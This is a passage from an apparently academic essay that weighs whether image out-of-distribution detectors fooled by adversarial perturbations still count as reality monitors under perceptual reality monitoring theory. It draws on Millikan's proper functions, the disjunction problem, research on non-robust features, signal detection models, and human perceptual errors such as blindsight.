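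The same reasoning applies to the monitor in PRM, which would be little better than no monitor if it let through nearly all internally generated signals. Similarly, a shop gains little from a banknote scanner that accepts every forgery made by someone who has studied the scanner, even if it rejects all the clumsy ones.

Anyone who concludes that the detector isn't a monitor must also assume that something that regularly fails at its job doesn't belong to the kind defined by that job. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives good reasons to reject this assumption. Hearts, thermometers and can openers are defined by their functions, and any of them can be defective. A diseased heart that can't pump is still a heart. Something with a function might even fail most of the time, as a mating display would if it usually attracted no mate.

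Millikan explains this by a thing's history. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed the function, and exists because they performed it. A thing can also derive its function from whatever produced it, so a device built to open cans on a new principle can be a can opener even if it doesn't work. By this standard, a detector that engineers built to flag unfamiliar inputs has that function however often attackers fool it.

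Millikan's account protects the detector less than it seems to. The detector's history gives it the function of flagging unfamiliar inputs, not of monitoring reality. Its history may also be the wrong thing to examine. Millikan considers an exact physical double of a person, formed by chance from scattered molecules, and accepts that the double's heart has no function because it lacks the right sort of history. Computational functionalism, the working hypothesis of Butlin and colleagues, implies that the double is conscious if the original is, because it performs the same computations. Anyone who uses their indicators to assess machines therefore has to ask what a detector does now, and can't rely on what its makers intended.

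A detector's current performance depends heavily on the conditions. The best undefended detectors rank nearly all pairs of images correctly when the images are unaltered, but can rank nearly all pairs wrongly under attack. Millikan discusses a similar problem about a mouse that tends to escape from cats. The mouse won't escape if it is under water or has just swallowed cyanide, and a cruel enough person could think of thousands of other conditions that would stop it. An adversarial attack similarly searches for conditions under which a detector fails.

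Millikan argues that only history determines which conditions are normal. Present averages don't, because throwing every other mouse into outer space would not change what is normal for the one left behind. Normal conditions for a mouse are roughly those in which its ancestors' behavior helped them survive. The nearest equivalent for a detector is the conditions in which engineers trained and selected it, and for undefended detectors these included no attacks. But if the engineers wanted the detector to protect a self-driving car from sabotage, attacks are among the conditions it has to handle, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues' complaint still applies.

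### A standard that no monitor could meet

Any physical monitor fails for some input, because it can assess only the evidence that reaches it. An internal event that produces exactly the same evidence as an outside object will fool it. If 30 spikes per second stand out clearly from the background, a monitor that relies on the signal-to-noise ratio will accept them whether a red dot or an electrode caused them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists LSD, microelectrodes, brain tumors and quantum fluctuations among the things that might trigger someone's mental representation of a dog when no dog is there.

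The purpose argument proves too much if it disqualifies a monitor for one fooling input, because human brains would then have no reality monitors and PRM would imply that nobody is conscious. That version of the argument would also be an example of what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence.

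The electrode and the adversarial perturbation are not equivalent, though. The electrode succeeds because it reproduces the evidence that a real dot would give, and no monitor with the same evidence could do better. A perturbed picture of a house number still contains plenty of evidence that it shows a house number, and the detector rejected it correctly before the change. So the size of the change matters, as does the share of images for which such a small change exists. For a detector whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, one can write both down:

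$$r(x)=\frac{|S(x)-\tau|}{\sum_i|w_i|},\qquad V(\varepsilon)=P\left(r(x)\le\varepsilon\right).$$

Here *r*(*x*) is the smallest budget that brings the image *x* to the threshold τ, ignoring the limits of the brightness range, and *V*(ε) is the share of images that a budget of ε can bring there. Every monitor fails for some input, but this means only that *V*(ε) rises above zero once ε is large enough, which is harmless. Undefended image detectors are a problem because *V*(ε) is often close to 1 even when ε is so small that a person barely notices the change.

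A fooling change can also be common in the sense that it often occurs without an attacker. Adversarial perturbations are extremely rare in this sense, because random noise almost never produces one. A detector can therefore be fragile on almost every image and still make few errors in ordinary use. This weakens the purpose argument as applied to reality monitors, because spontaneous firing, memory and expectation are not optimized to exploit a monitor's weak points.

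### What the score tracks

A detector could make no mistakes in normal conditions and still not be a monitor, if its score follows something other than familiarity. The main evidence for this possibility is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, where Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary image collections contain patterns that predict the correct label but that people don't notice.

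They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\right]>0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose the average of *y f*(*x*) is 0.3, and an attacker can shift *f* by 0.5 on any image. The worst-case average is −0.2, so a feature that normally indicates the right class indicates the wrong one under attack. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, robust or not.

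To test whether networks learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. They began with an ordinary classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each training image they chose a target class, perturbed the image slightly so that the classifier would assign it to that class, and replaced the label with the target. A picture of a dog might be perturbed toward "cat" and labelled "cat", but it would still look like a dog to people. They trained a new network on these images alone, then tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

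When they chose the targets at random, the new network labelled 63.3 percent of the ordinary images correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a network with normal training. In another version, the target depended on the original class, so that every image of a dog, for example, might be given the target "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats, but the new network still labelled 43.7 percent of the ordinary images correctly. With a collection of larger photographs, the two versions gave 87.9 and 64.4 percent, compared with 96.6 percent for normal training.

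The version with systematic targets is the stronger evidence. When the targets are random, the perturbation can add a little visible information about the target class, and Gabriel Goh showed that a network could gain a small amount of accuracy from it. When the targets are systematic, the visible shapes consistently favor the wrong answer. Eric Wallace objected that the first classifier had learned from correct labels and that the perturbations transmitted what it had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only non-robust features could have carried that information.

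Ilyas and colleagues tested classifiers, not out-of-distribution detectors. Their results probably bear on detectors too, because a familiarity score computed from a classifier that relies on non-robust features presumably depends on them as well. They also note that some adversarial examples don't exploit useful non-robust features, so even a complete account of these features would not explain every fooled detector.

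Suppose a detector's score depends on a fine pattern that usually accompanies familiar images. An attacker adds the pattern to a picture of a house number, and the score rises. If the score represents the presence of the pattern, it is still accurate, and the attack would have fooled the engineers who took the score for a measure of familiarity, but not the detector. On this account, the detector was never monitoring familiarity, even when its verdicts were correct.

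### What makes an error an error

The argument assumes that the score represents the hidden pattern, but it could just as well represent familiarity and be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor gave its best-known formulation in 1984. On the simplest causal theory of meaning, a mental state represents whatever causes it, so a state that dogs cause represents dogs. But a fox in poor light may cause the same state. Fodor asked why the state should then mean "dog" and be mistaken about the fox, instead of meaning "dog or fox" and being correct.

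On the simplest causal theory of meaning, a fooled detector can't be wrong, because its high scores mean "familiar image or attacked outlier". The same theory makes the brain's monitor infallible, because its favorable verdicts would mean "real signal or convincing noise". If this disqualified the detector, it would also disqualify the brain's monitor. The content argument therefore needs a theory of meaning on which the brain's monitor can be wrong but the detector can't.

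Even if a state represents only what causes it in normal conditions, a high score could mean either "familiar" or that the hidden pattern is present. This restriction excludes attacked images, but it doesn't rule out either meaning, because familiarity and the hidden pattern occur together in normal conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) discusses a close parallel from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Some ocean bacteria need oxygen-free water and contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, which leads them down to the oxygen-free sediment. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their death. If the function of the tiny magnets is to indicate oxygen-free water, this is an error, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly even though the bacteria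 die. The hidden pattern corresponds to the magnetic field, familiarity to the oxygen-free water, and the attacker to the person with the bar magnet.

Dretske suggested that a creature represents a distant condition, rather than a nearby sign of it, only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect that condition. An ordinary detector would fail this test, because it computes its score the same way for every input and learns nothing after training. But the test is controversial, partly because it seems to imply that innate perceptual systems can't misrepresent anything.

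Millikan's theory of content gives the detector more support. She holds that a signal represents whatever must be true for the system using it to do its job in the normal way. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, but its visual signal represents food, because only food explains how snapping benefited the frog's ancestors. If a larger system acts on the classifier's label whenever the familiarity score is high, its success depends on the label being right. A high score would then represent the label as trustworthy, and accepting an attacked image of a house number would be a genuine error. The theory would not support a detector whose score nothing uses.

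Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the disjunction problem, so the content argument is incomplete. For the same reason, a defender of the detector cannot assume that the score means "familiar" just because engineers called it that.

### Features, shortcuts or artifacts

The content argument also depends on what the hidden patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether these patterns carry much information about the images. They built image sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, the networks learned without labels by matching altered versions of the same image, filling in missing patches, or removing added noise. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned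 and compared its accuracy with that of the same method on natural images.

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust features gave 64.5 percent of the natural accuracy under training with labels but only 14.1 percent under training by noise removal. The robust features gave 88.0 and 86.1 percent. On CIFAR-10, the worst result among the four methods was 79.1 percent for robust features and 30.7 percent for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. Since they extracted these features from networks trained with labels, the result may partly show that each method has its own shortcuts. Either way, a detector that relies on such shortcuts is worse off than one that relies on subtle but general properties of the world.

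Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, proposes that some of the patterns are processing artifacts. These are systematic effects of the interaction between an instrument and the world, rather than properties of the source or random noise. One of his examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden jump in a signal, it overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

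Whether an artifact is a defect can depend on the purpose of the measurement. Buckner suggests that the overshoot could help someone measure the frequency of a heartbeat, but could cause a serious mistake if they were measuring the heart's voltage to calibrate a pacemaker. He also warns against dismissing every pattern that people can't see. Many animals have four types of color receptor instead of the usual human three, and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people miss.

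A predictive artifact may be good evidence for a detector that only sorts images, but it is more troubling in a candidate reality monitor. A reality monitor is supposed to keep internally generated activity from being taken for a sign of the outside world, and an artifact arises partly inside the system that processes the image. A detector that mistakes its own network's artifacts for evidence of familiarity therefore makes nearly the kind of error that HOT-2 requires a system to avoid.

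A newer explanation locates much of the problem inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that networks can represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features share neurons. This arrangement, called superposition, works because most features are absent from most images. Its cost is that activating one feature slightly activates others. If an attacker activates each interfering feature *i* by an amount *a<sub>i</sub>*, and its overlap with a target feature is *c<sub>i</sub>*, the target changes by

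$$\sum_i a_i c_i.$$

An interfering feature with an activation of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.05 contributes only 0.0025, but 200 such features contribute 0.5. Small pixel changes add up the same way in a linear score.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training on attacked inputs reduced the superposition. In a full-sized image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly. An attack with many small steps raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. They could not vary superposition directly there, so they can't say how much of the classifier's vulnerability it explains. They also note that researchers still have no consensus on the cause of adversarial examples.

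If Gorton and Lewis are right, the content argument is weaker. The score could depend on the proper feature, such as the shape of an animal, and the attack could activate that feature when no animal is present. This would be more like face-selective cells firing spontaneously than like bacteria following a magnet. The detector would be misreporting familiarity, not correctly reporting something else. Their view is also compatible with the experiment on seemingly mislabelled images, if the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful features and a new network can learn from them.

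### Competence and performance

A system may also fail to show an ability it has. Cognitive scientists call the underlying knowledge competence and the observable behavior performance. Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction in linguistics in 1965, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies it to language models. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that researchers should apply the distinction before they draw conclusions from machines' strange errors.

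Infants, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at objects that seem to float than at supported ones, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall. Better tests can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar.

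Firestone finds both outcomes in machines. Image classifiers often rely on texture and label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. When researchers trained such networks on pictures whose texture did not indicate the class, the networks learned to use shape. But nine networks that could learn to judge whether two shapes touched did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone takes this to be a deep limitation.

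The distinction helps the case for a fooled detector only modestly. An infant who drops a toy can reveal what it knows by looking, but a detector has no second behavior that might show it recognized the outlier. Researchers could credit it with a hidden competence only if they found the correct verdict somewhere in the network during the attack, or recovered it by removing some superficial limit on the input or output. A correct verdict after retraining would be weaker evidence, because retraining might give the detector an ability it previously lacked.

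### Working for the right reason

The purpose argument still holds as a claim about degree. A detector is a worse candidate for a reality monitor when smaller changes fool it and when such changes occur in more images and circumstances. No particular error rate marks the point where it stops being a monitor.

The content argument sets a sharper condition: in normal conditions, the detector should work for the right reason. Its score should track the features that make the system's perceptual state accurate, not merely something that usually accompanies them. A detector that meets this condition but fails under attack is still a monitor, though a defective one, just as a diseased heart is still a heart. A detector that doesn't meet the condition is not a monitor, even if it never makes a mistake in ordinary use.

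Extreme fragility is evidence that a detector fails this condition, because a verdict that flips while the picture's content stays the same may never have depended on that content. The evidence is not conclusive. The earlier linear detector, for example, scores familiar images 0.8 higher on average than outliers, and its absolute weights add up to 30.72. Each pixel value therefore differs between the two groups by an average of 0.8/30.72, or about 6.6/255, in the direction of its weight. These differences are real and the detector uses them correctly, but they are so small that a budget of 8/255 can more than cancel them.

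An experiment modelled on that of Ilyas and colleagues could help to separate the possibilities. Researchers would alter outliers until a detector accepted them, and label them familiar. They would also alter familiar images until it rejected them, label those as outliers, and train a second detector on all the altered images. If the second detector could tell unaltered familiar images from unaltered outliers, patterns that people don't notice would be enough to produce the usual verdicts, and the first detector would be more likely to have relied on them. If it did no better than chance, the attack would more probably be exploiting a quirk of the first network, and there would be less reason to think that the first detector's score had always tracked the wrong thing.

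## The view that the theory predicts such errors

PRM allows the brain's reality monitor to make mistakes. If the monitor relies on wrong assumptions about how noise varies over time or between groups of neurons, it will accept some noise as real or reject some real signals. Michel cites several human errors that fit this pattern as evidence for the theory.

Michel's argument is only about people, but it could also be used to defend the view that a fooled detector is still a monitor. If the theory behind HOT-2 predicts that a working monitor makes mistakes, then a mistake is no reason to deny that something is a monitor, and an attacked detector is just a monitor whose assumptions have failed. How well the argument applies to detectors depends on how closely the human errors resemble those caused by adversarial perturbations.

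### A criterion in the wrong place

Signal detection theory, a mathematical framework that psychologists use to study decisions under noise, shows how a wrong assumption leads to errors. Suppose a single number *x* describes how active a group of neurons is at one moment. When the neurons are only firing spontaneously, *x* follows a bell curve with mean μ<sub>N</sub>. When a real stimulus drives them, the mean is μ<sub>S</sub>. Both curves have the same spread, or standard deviation, σ. The monitor accepts the activity as real if *x* is above the criterion *c*, so it accepts these shares of noise and signals:

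$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{noise})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_N-c}{\sigma}\right),\qquad P(\text{accept}\mid\text{signal})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_S-c}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. How well the activity separates signals from noise is a different matter, and depends on the distance between the two means relative to the spread. Psychologists call this quantity sensitivity, or *d*′, and it also fixes the AUROC:

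$$d'=\frac{\mu_S-\mu_N}{\sigma},\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Neither formula includes the criterion, so a monitor with good evidence can still make many errors if its criterion is in the wrong place.

Suppose noise has a mean of 0 and signals a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the criterion is halfway between them, at 1. The monitor accepts 84 percent of signals and 16 percent of noise. If all activity rises by 0.5 while the criterion stays at 1, the monitor accepts 93 percent of signals but also 31 percent of noise. If all activity instead shrinks to 40 percent of its original size, signals average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the monitor accepts only 31 percent of signals and almost no noise. In both cases signals and noise are as easy to separate as before, and moving the criterion would restore the original error rates.

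The table also includes two changes that matter for the human evidence. The last column gives the criterion at which false acceptances and false rejections would be equally common.

| Change, with the criterion still at 1 | Noise accepted | Signals accepted | AUROC | Balanced criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 84% | 0.92 | 1 |
| All activity rises by 0.5 | 31% | 93% | 0.92 | 1.5 |
| All activity shrinks to 40% | 0.6% | 31% | 0.92 | 0.4 |
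| All activity grows to 150% | 25% | 91% | 0.92 | 1.5 |
| Only the spread grows, by 12% | 19% | 81% | 0.90 | 1 |

### Excitable cortex and injected noise

Neurons in the visual cortex fire more easily at some moments than at others. Michel suggests that the monitor doesn't track these changes in excitability and relies on an average instead. If so, all activity should rise when excitability is high while the criterion stays the same, as in the second row of the table.

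Researchers estimate excitability from alpha waves, a rhythm of about 8 to 13 cycles per second in electrical recordings from the scalp. Weak alpha waves indicate high excitability. When people had to say whether a faint stimulus was present, they reported more stimuli that weren't there when excitability was high just before the trial. When they had to choose between two possible stimuli, high excitability was associated with higher ratings of confidence and visibility but not with more correct answers. The model can account for both results. If activity rises equally for both alternatives, more of it passes the criterion, but the difference between the alternatives stays the same, so choices don't improve.

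People in an excitable state may see nothing extra and just be more willing to say yes. Michel and Lau give some reasons to doubt this in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* Changes in perception typically alter people's confidence, but response biases, such as those produced by rewarding people for saying yes, often don't. They also cite an experiment in which researchers used light to control neurons in the visual cortex of mice, which shifted the animals' criterion with little effect on their sensitivity. The changes came too unpredictably for the mice to have adopted a new strategy each time. However, *Distinct alpha networks modulate different aspects of perceptual decision-making* (2025) linked more conservative decisions to stronger alpha waves in a sensorimotor network about a quarter of a second before the stimulus. An effect in that network could as easily be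 on the response as on perception, although the result only narrowly reached statistical significance.

Another explanation is that people base their confidence only on the evidence for the option they chose. More activity everywhere might then make them more confident even without a misplaced criterion. Rahnev reviews this idea in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026) and finds that most of the evidence is against it. For example, when people judge which of two circles contains more dots, they are less confident if the numbers are closer. In Rahnev's simulation, however, someone who followed this rule would be highly confident in 27 percent of trials with 100 and 80 dots and in 43 percent of trials with 100 and 99 dots.

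A more direct test disturbs the visual cortex. Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2011), in *Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex decreases accuracy*, used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends a brief magnetic pulse through the skull. Participants saw a small bar for 33 milliseconds, said whether it tilted left or right, and rated their confidence as high or low. The pulse came 100 milliseconds after the bar appeared and was aimed at either the visual cortex or, as a control, the top of the head. The pulses were too weak to make anyone see flashes, and no participant noticed a difference in the bars.

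The analysis included only six people. Stimulating the visual cortex reduced *d*′ in all of them, by 0.16 on average, which corresponds to about 2.5 percent fewer correct answers. Confidence rose in five and stayed the same in the other.

Michel attributes this result, like the effect of excitability, to a monitor that fails to adjust to more active neurons. Rahnev and colleagues' own analysis suggests a slightly different mechanism. Of the five models they compared, the best-fitting one did not change the average activity but widened its spread by about 12 percent. A hypothetical example shows why this would raise confidence. Suppose left-tilted bars produce an average activity of −0.75 and right-tilted bars +0.75, with a spread of 1, and people are highly confident when the activity is above 1 or below −1. They answer correctly in 77 percent of trials and are highly confident in 44 percent.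 If the spread grows to 1.12 and the criteria stay the same, *d*′ falls from 1.5 to 1.34 and correct answers fall to 75 percent, but high confidence rises to 47 percent. This happens because the extra noise pushes the activity past the confidence criteria more often, sometimes on the wrong side.

The finding may not hold for all magnetic stimulation. Stronger pulses have reduced both accuracy and confidence, as have weak pulses in one study with moving stimuli. Participants might also have adjusted their criteria deliberately, because the experimenters had asked them to use both confidence ratings about equally. Rahnev and colleagues think this unlikely, since the difference in confidence was largest at the start, before participants had experienced both kinds of stimulation.

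They also inferred the extra noise from behavior rather than measuring it. *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* (2016) raises this problem and describes a way to avoid it. The researchers made displays of moving dots more erratic without changing their average motion, and checked the effect by recording from motion-sensitive neurons. According to Rahnev's review, the erratic displays made people more confident but no more accurate. This result supports the same explanation without relying on a magnetic pulse whose effects on neurons are uncertain.

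### Blindsight and the edge of vision

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have blindsight. They report seeing little or nothing in part of their visual field, but can answer certain questions about what is there much better than chance, in some tests getting more than 90 percent right. Yoshi Ko and Lau proposed in 2012 that the damage weakens all activity, spontaneous and stimulus-driven, while the monitor keeps its old criterion. Michel adopts this explanation. In the model, this is the case where activity shrinks to 40 percent. The information survives, so the person can use it, but the monitor rejects most of the signals.

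The best evidence comes from a patient known as GY, whose damage mainly affected the right side of his visual field. In an experiment that Michel and Lau describe, researchers showed weaker stimuli on his normal side so that he could tell them apart equally well on both sides. He reported awareness in 43 percent of trials on the normal side and 3 percent on the blind side. A fixed criterion can produce a gap this large. If *d*′ is 2 on both sides, 43 percent of normal signals exceed a criterion of about 2.18, but only 3 percent exceed it if all activity shrinks to 56 percent of normal.

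The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks that patients like GY see consciously, but so poorly and strangely that they hesitate to call it seeing. If so, the conservative criterion governs what they report, and we don't need a monitor that wrongly rejects signals to explain their perception. Michel and Lau reply that GY was as willing to bet money on his answers on his blind side as on his sighted side, so he was not generally more cautious there. His bets on the blind side were also less closely related to whether he was right, as one would expect if he lacked direct awareness of what he had seen. Michel and Lau accept that yes-or-no answers alone can't show which criterion has moved.

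One of GY's results doesn't fit the simplest version of the model. According to signal detection theory, a person's sensitivity when choosing between two alternatives should be √2 times their sensitivity when saying whether a single stimulus is present. This held on GY's normal side, and for moving stimuli on his blind side. For still stimuli on his blind side, he was worse at detection than the rule predicts. Shrinking all activity can't cause that, because it leaves both sensitivities unchanged. Michel and Lau suggest that his criterion for responding varied from trial to trial because he had no conscious experience to anchor it, which is plausible but is an extra assumption.

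Blindsight also fits PRM if the monitor makes no error. Some visual information bypasses the primary visual cortex on its way to the rest of the brain, and those signals might never reach the monitor. Only Ko and Lau's version, in which the monitor receives the signal and misjudges it, helps the case for fooled detectors. Their version also implies that the monitor can be very slow to learn, since GY still couldn't judge his blind-side answers accurately after years of living with the condition and taking part in experiments.

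Peripheral vision may involve the opposite mistake. In several studies, people were more likely to report an absent stimulus at the edge of the visual field, and were too confident about what they had seen there. Michel suggests that the monitor underestimates how noisy peripheral vision is, or wrongly assumes a certain shape for the noise distribution. Suppose peripheral activity has a spread of 1.5, and researchers use a stronger stimulus, with a mean of 3, so that *d*′ is still 2. A criterion of 1, which suits central vision, then accepts 25 percent of the noise.

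The monitor can make these errors even if it partly adjusts for the difference. Rahnev notes that people do adjust to changes in noise, but not enough. If the peripheral criterion moved from 1 to 1.2, short of the balanced value of 1.5, the monitor would still accept 21 percent of the noise.

Rahnev considers neglect of this kind the most promising explanation for most known mismatches between confidence and accuracy. But the evidence for overconfidence in peripheral vision is mixed. A 2024 study found no mismatch at 10 to 40 degrees from the center of gaze, and a 2021 study found that people were underconfident. A 2025 study that asked people to categorize whole scenes, a task better suited to peripheral vision, found overconfidence again. The evidence that people too readily judge things to be present in the periphery is more consistent.

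### Real objects that resemble internal signals

Michel also predicts that researchers can trick the monitor with real stimuli whose signals resemble the kind it should discard. His first example is an image stabilized on the retina. The eyes are always moving slightly, so the image of a stationary object shifts across the retina. If an experimenter attaches a tiny projector to a contact lens, the projected picture moves with the eye and always falls on the same spot. Images of outside objects hardly ever stay fixed like this, but the shadows of things inside the eye do, such as those of the retina's blood vessels. PRM therefore predicts that the picture will vanish from consciousness, and it usually does.

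The most obvious rival explanation is adaptation. Many visual neurons respond mainly to change, so their activity might fade when the image stops moving across the retina, leaving the monitor no signal to reject. Michel cites a 2015 review by Rozhkova and Nikolaev, who concluded that adaptation alone can't explain all the findings and proposed an "interpretation mechanism" that resembles the monitor. But adaptation could still explain much of the fading.

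In motion-induced blindness, a bright yellow disc stays still in front of a rotating grid of blue crosses. When people keep their eyes still, the disc repeatedly disappears from their view, although it remains on the screen. Joshua New and Brian Scholl compare the disc to a scotoma, a blind spot that usually results from damage to the retina. A scotoma also stays in place while the scene behind it moves, and it would be useful for the visual system to ignore it. Michel takes this to mean that the monitor may discard the disc's signal because it looks like a flaw in the eye.

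Other explanations of motion-induced blindness don't involve a judgment about what is real. The moving crosses might outcompete the disc for attention, or the visual system might adapt to the disc's edges and fill the gap with the background. To distinguish these explanations from an error by the monitor, researchers would need to show that the disc's signal was still strong when it reached the monitor. If the signal had already weakened, the disc would have disappeared because the monitor received no usable signal, not because it was tricked.

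### Gershman's discriminator

All of these errors come from assumptions that happen to be wrong. In Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, errors have a deeper source, because the brain trains one of its parts to cause them. The psychologist Samuel Gershman proposes that the brain learns to perceive in roughly the way that a generative adversarial network learns to make images. When sensory data *x* arrive, the generator infers their hidden causes *z*. The generator can also run in the other direction, starting from imagined causes and producing simulated data. The discriminator receives pairs of data and causes from both processes, and *D*(*x*, *z*) is the probability it assigns to the data being real. The two parts train on one objective:

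$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\log D(x,z)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}\left[\log\left(1-D(x,z)\right)\right].$$

As in OpenGAN, the discriminator tries to make this quantity large and the generator tries to make it small.

For a fixed generator, one can work out the best possible discriminator. Let *r*(*x*, *z*) be how often a pair occurs with real data and *q*(*x*, *z*) how often it occurs with simulated data. The pair contributes *r* log *D* + *q* log(1 − *D*) to the objective, which is largest when

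$$D^*(x,z)=\frac{r(x,z)}{r(x,z)+q(x,z)}.$$

If a pair is three times as common with real data as with simulations, the best discriminator assigns it a 0.75 probability of being real. As the generator improves, *q* gets closer to *r*. If the generator becomes perfect, the two are equal for every pair and the probability is always 0.5. No discriminator could then do better than guess, because nothing in the simulations distinguishes them from real data.

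The same thing happens in the signal detection model if the noise is a simulation that keeps improving. Suppose real and simulated signals are equally common, both with a standard deviation of 1, and real ones average 2. When simulations average 0, the best criterion is 1, and a discriminator using it is right 84 percent of the time. Even with the best criterion for each case, accuracy falls to 69 percent when simulations average 1, 54 percent when they average 1.8, and 50 percent when they average 2.

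Gershman uses this contest to explain a puzzle about experience. Someone looking at a wall seems to see its wallpaper in detail even at the edge of vision, where the eye picks up little of it. They may be equally sure that the wallpaper continues behind their head, but they don't seem to see it there. So the strength of a belief can't explain why something looks real. Gershman suggests that the generator's simulations of peripheral vision are good enough to pass the discriminator, while its simulations of what lies behind the head are not. He also applies the account to delusions about people's identity, such as Capgras and Fregoli.

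Gershman calls his discussion "rampantly speculative", and PRM doesn't depend on it. But his account does predict, among other things, that people with a damaged discriminator should learn the regularities of their surroundings less accurately, because their brains would treat imagined events as real data. It also adds to the case for fooled detectors the idea that a monitor could work exactly as designed and still accept many simulations, because another part of the same system had learned to produce convincing ones.

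### Why a fooled score is different

The main objection is that an adversarial perturbation can reverse the order of noise and signals, which a misplaced criterion can't do. High excitability raises noise and signals together, so their order stays the same, the AUROC remains 0.92, and a better criterion would solve the problem. If an attacker could instead raise all the noise in the model by 2 and lower all the signals by 2, the two curves would change places, and the monitor would accept 84 percent of the noise and 16 percent of the signals. The AUROC would fall to 0.08, and every criterion would do worse than guessing.

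Injected noise makes signals only slightly harder to separate. In the model, a 12 percent wider spread reduces the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90. For image detectors, the counterpart of this human error is the effect of random noise, which is also usually small.

Artificial networks can also make the human kind of error. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023) simulated the magnetic stimulation experiment by adding random noise to the first layer of a neural network, and the network's sensitivity fell while its confidence rose. Rahnev describes a 2024 study in which networks of three different designs were more confident about stronger stimuli even when they were no more accurate. The researchers inspected the networks' internal activity and found that the stronger stimuli produced a wider spread that the networks didn't correct for. PRM's tolerance of human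 error should extend to mistakes like these, but a detector that is vulnerable to tiny designed changes has a further weakness.

Gershman's account doesn't predict that weakness either. His discriminator's accuracy falls to chance because a perfect simulation contains no evidence that it is a simulation, whereas an attacked outlier still contains plenty of evidence that it is an outlier.

Stabilized images and motion-induced blindness are closer to an adversarial attack. The experimenter designs a display to cause a false rejection, and the object that disappears is real and often bright. A more lenient criterion might not help, because a monitor lenient enough to accept the projected picture might also accept the shadows of blood vessels. But the experimenter removes or reverses a cue that normally distinguishes outside objects from flaws in the eye, so rejecting the signal is reasonable.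 The same method also works on many pictures and people, whereas an attacker usually calculates a separate pattern for each image.

How much this difference matters depends on what the attack exploits. The attack may add a faint pattern that normally accompanies familiar images, as the results of Ilyas and colleagues suggest for classifiers. If so, it produces a useful cue without the thing that cue usually indicates, as the projector on the contact lens does, although people can't see the faint pattern. If the attack instead exploits a quirk of one network that carries no information about images in general, none of Michel's examples is comparable.

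If Gorton and Lewis are right that attacks activate a network's proper features through interference, the closest comparison is with electrical stimulation of the brain. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of research on stimulating the visual cortex, describes an experiment in which monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and could opt out of a decision for a small but certain reward. Weak currents in a motion-sensitive area biased their choices toward the direction the stimulated neurons respond to most strongly, but did not make them less confident overall. The effect resembled a real change in the motion plus a little extra noise, so the rest of the brain apparently treated the artificial signal much like a real one. But the current reached the neurons directly, so the experiment doesn't show that a small change to what the eyes receive could have the same effect.

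Even a close resemblance would give only limited support for counting the detector as a monitor. PRM predicts that monitors make errors, but many things that make errors are not monitors. A thermometer painted to read 20 degrees is usually wrong, but its errors are no reason to think it measures temperature. The prediction removes an objection to the detector but gives no positive reason to accept it. It also sets no limit on how small a change can cause an error, so it isn't an excuse for every degree of fragility.

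Gershman's generator is the closest thing to an attacker in these accounts. It learns from the discriminator's mistakes how to produce data that the discriminator will accept, much as an attacker uses a detector's gradient to alter an image. But his discriminator also keeps learning and can use each simulation that fools it to get better at rejecting the next, whereas an ordinary detector stays the same while the attacker searches for its weak points. A brain with such a discriminator might correct some of its weaknesses this way, though Gershman leaves open how neurons could carry out the learning. Past training against a generator does not by itself protect a discriminator, since OpenGAN's discriminators had that training and attacks still pushed their AUROC well below chance.

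## The view that a detector's role decides, not its error rate

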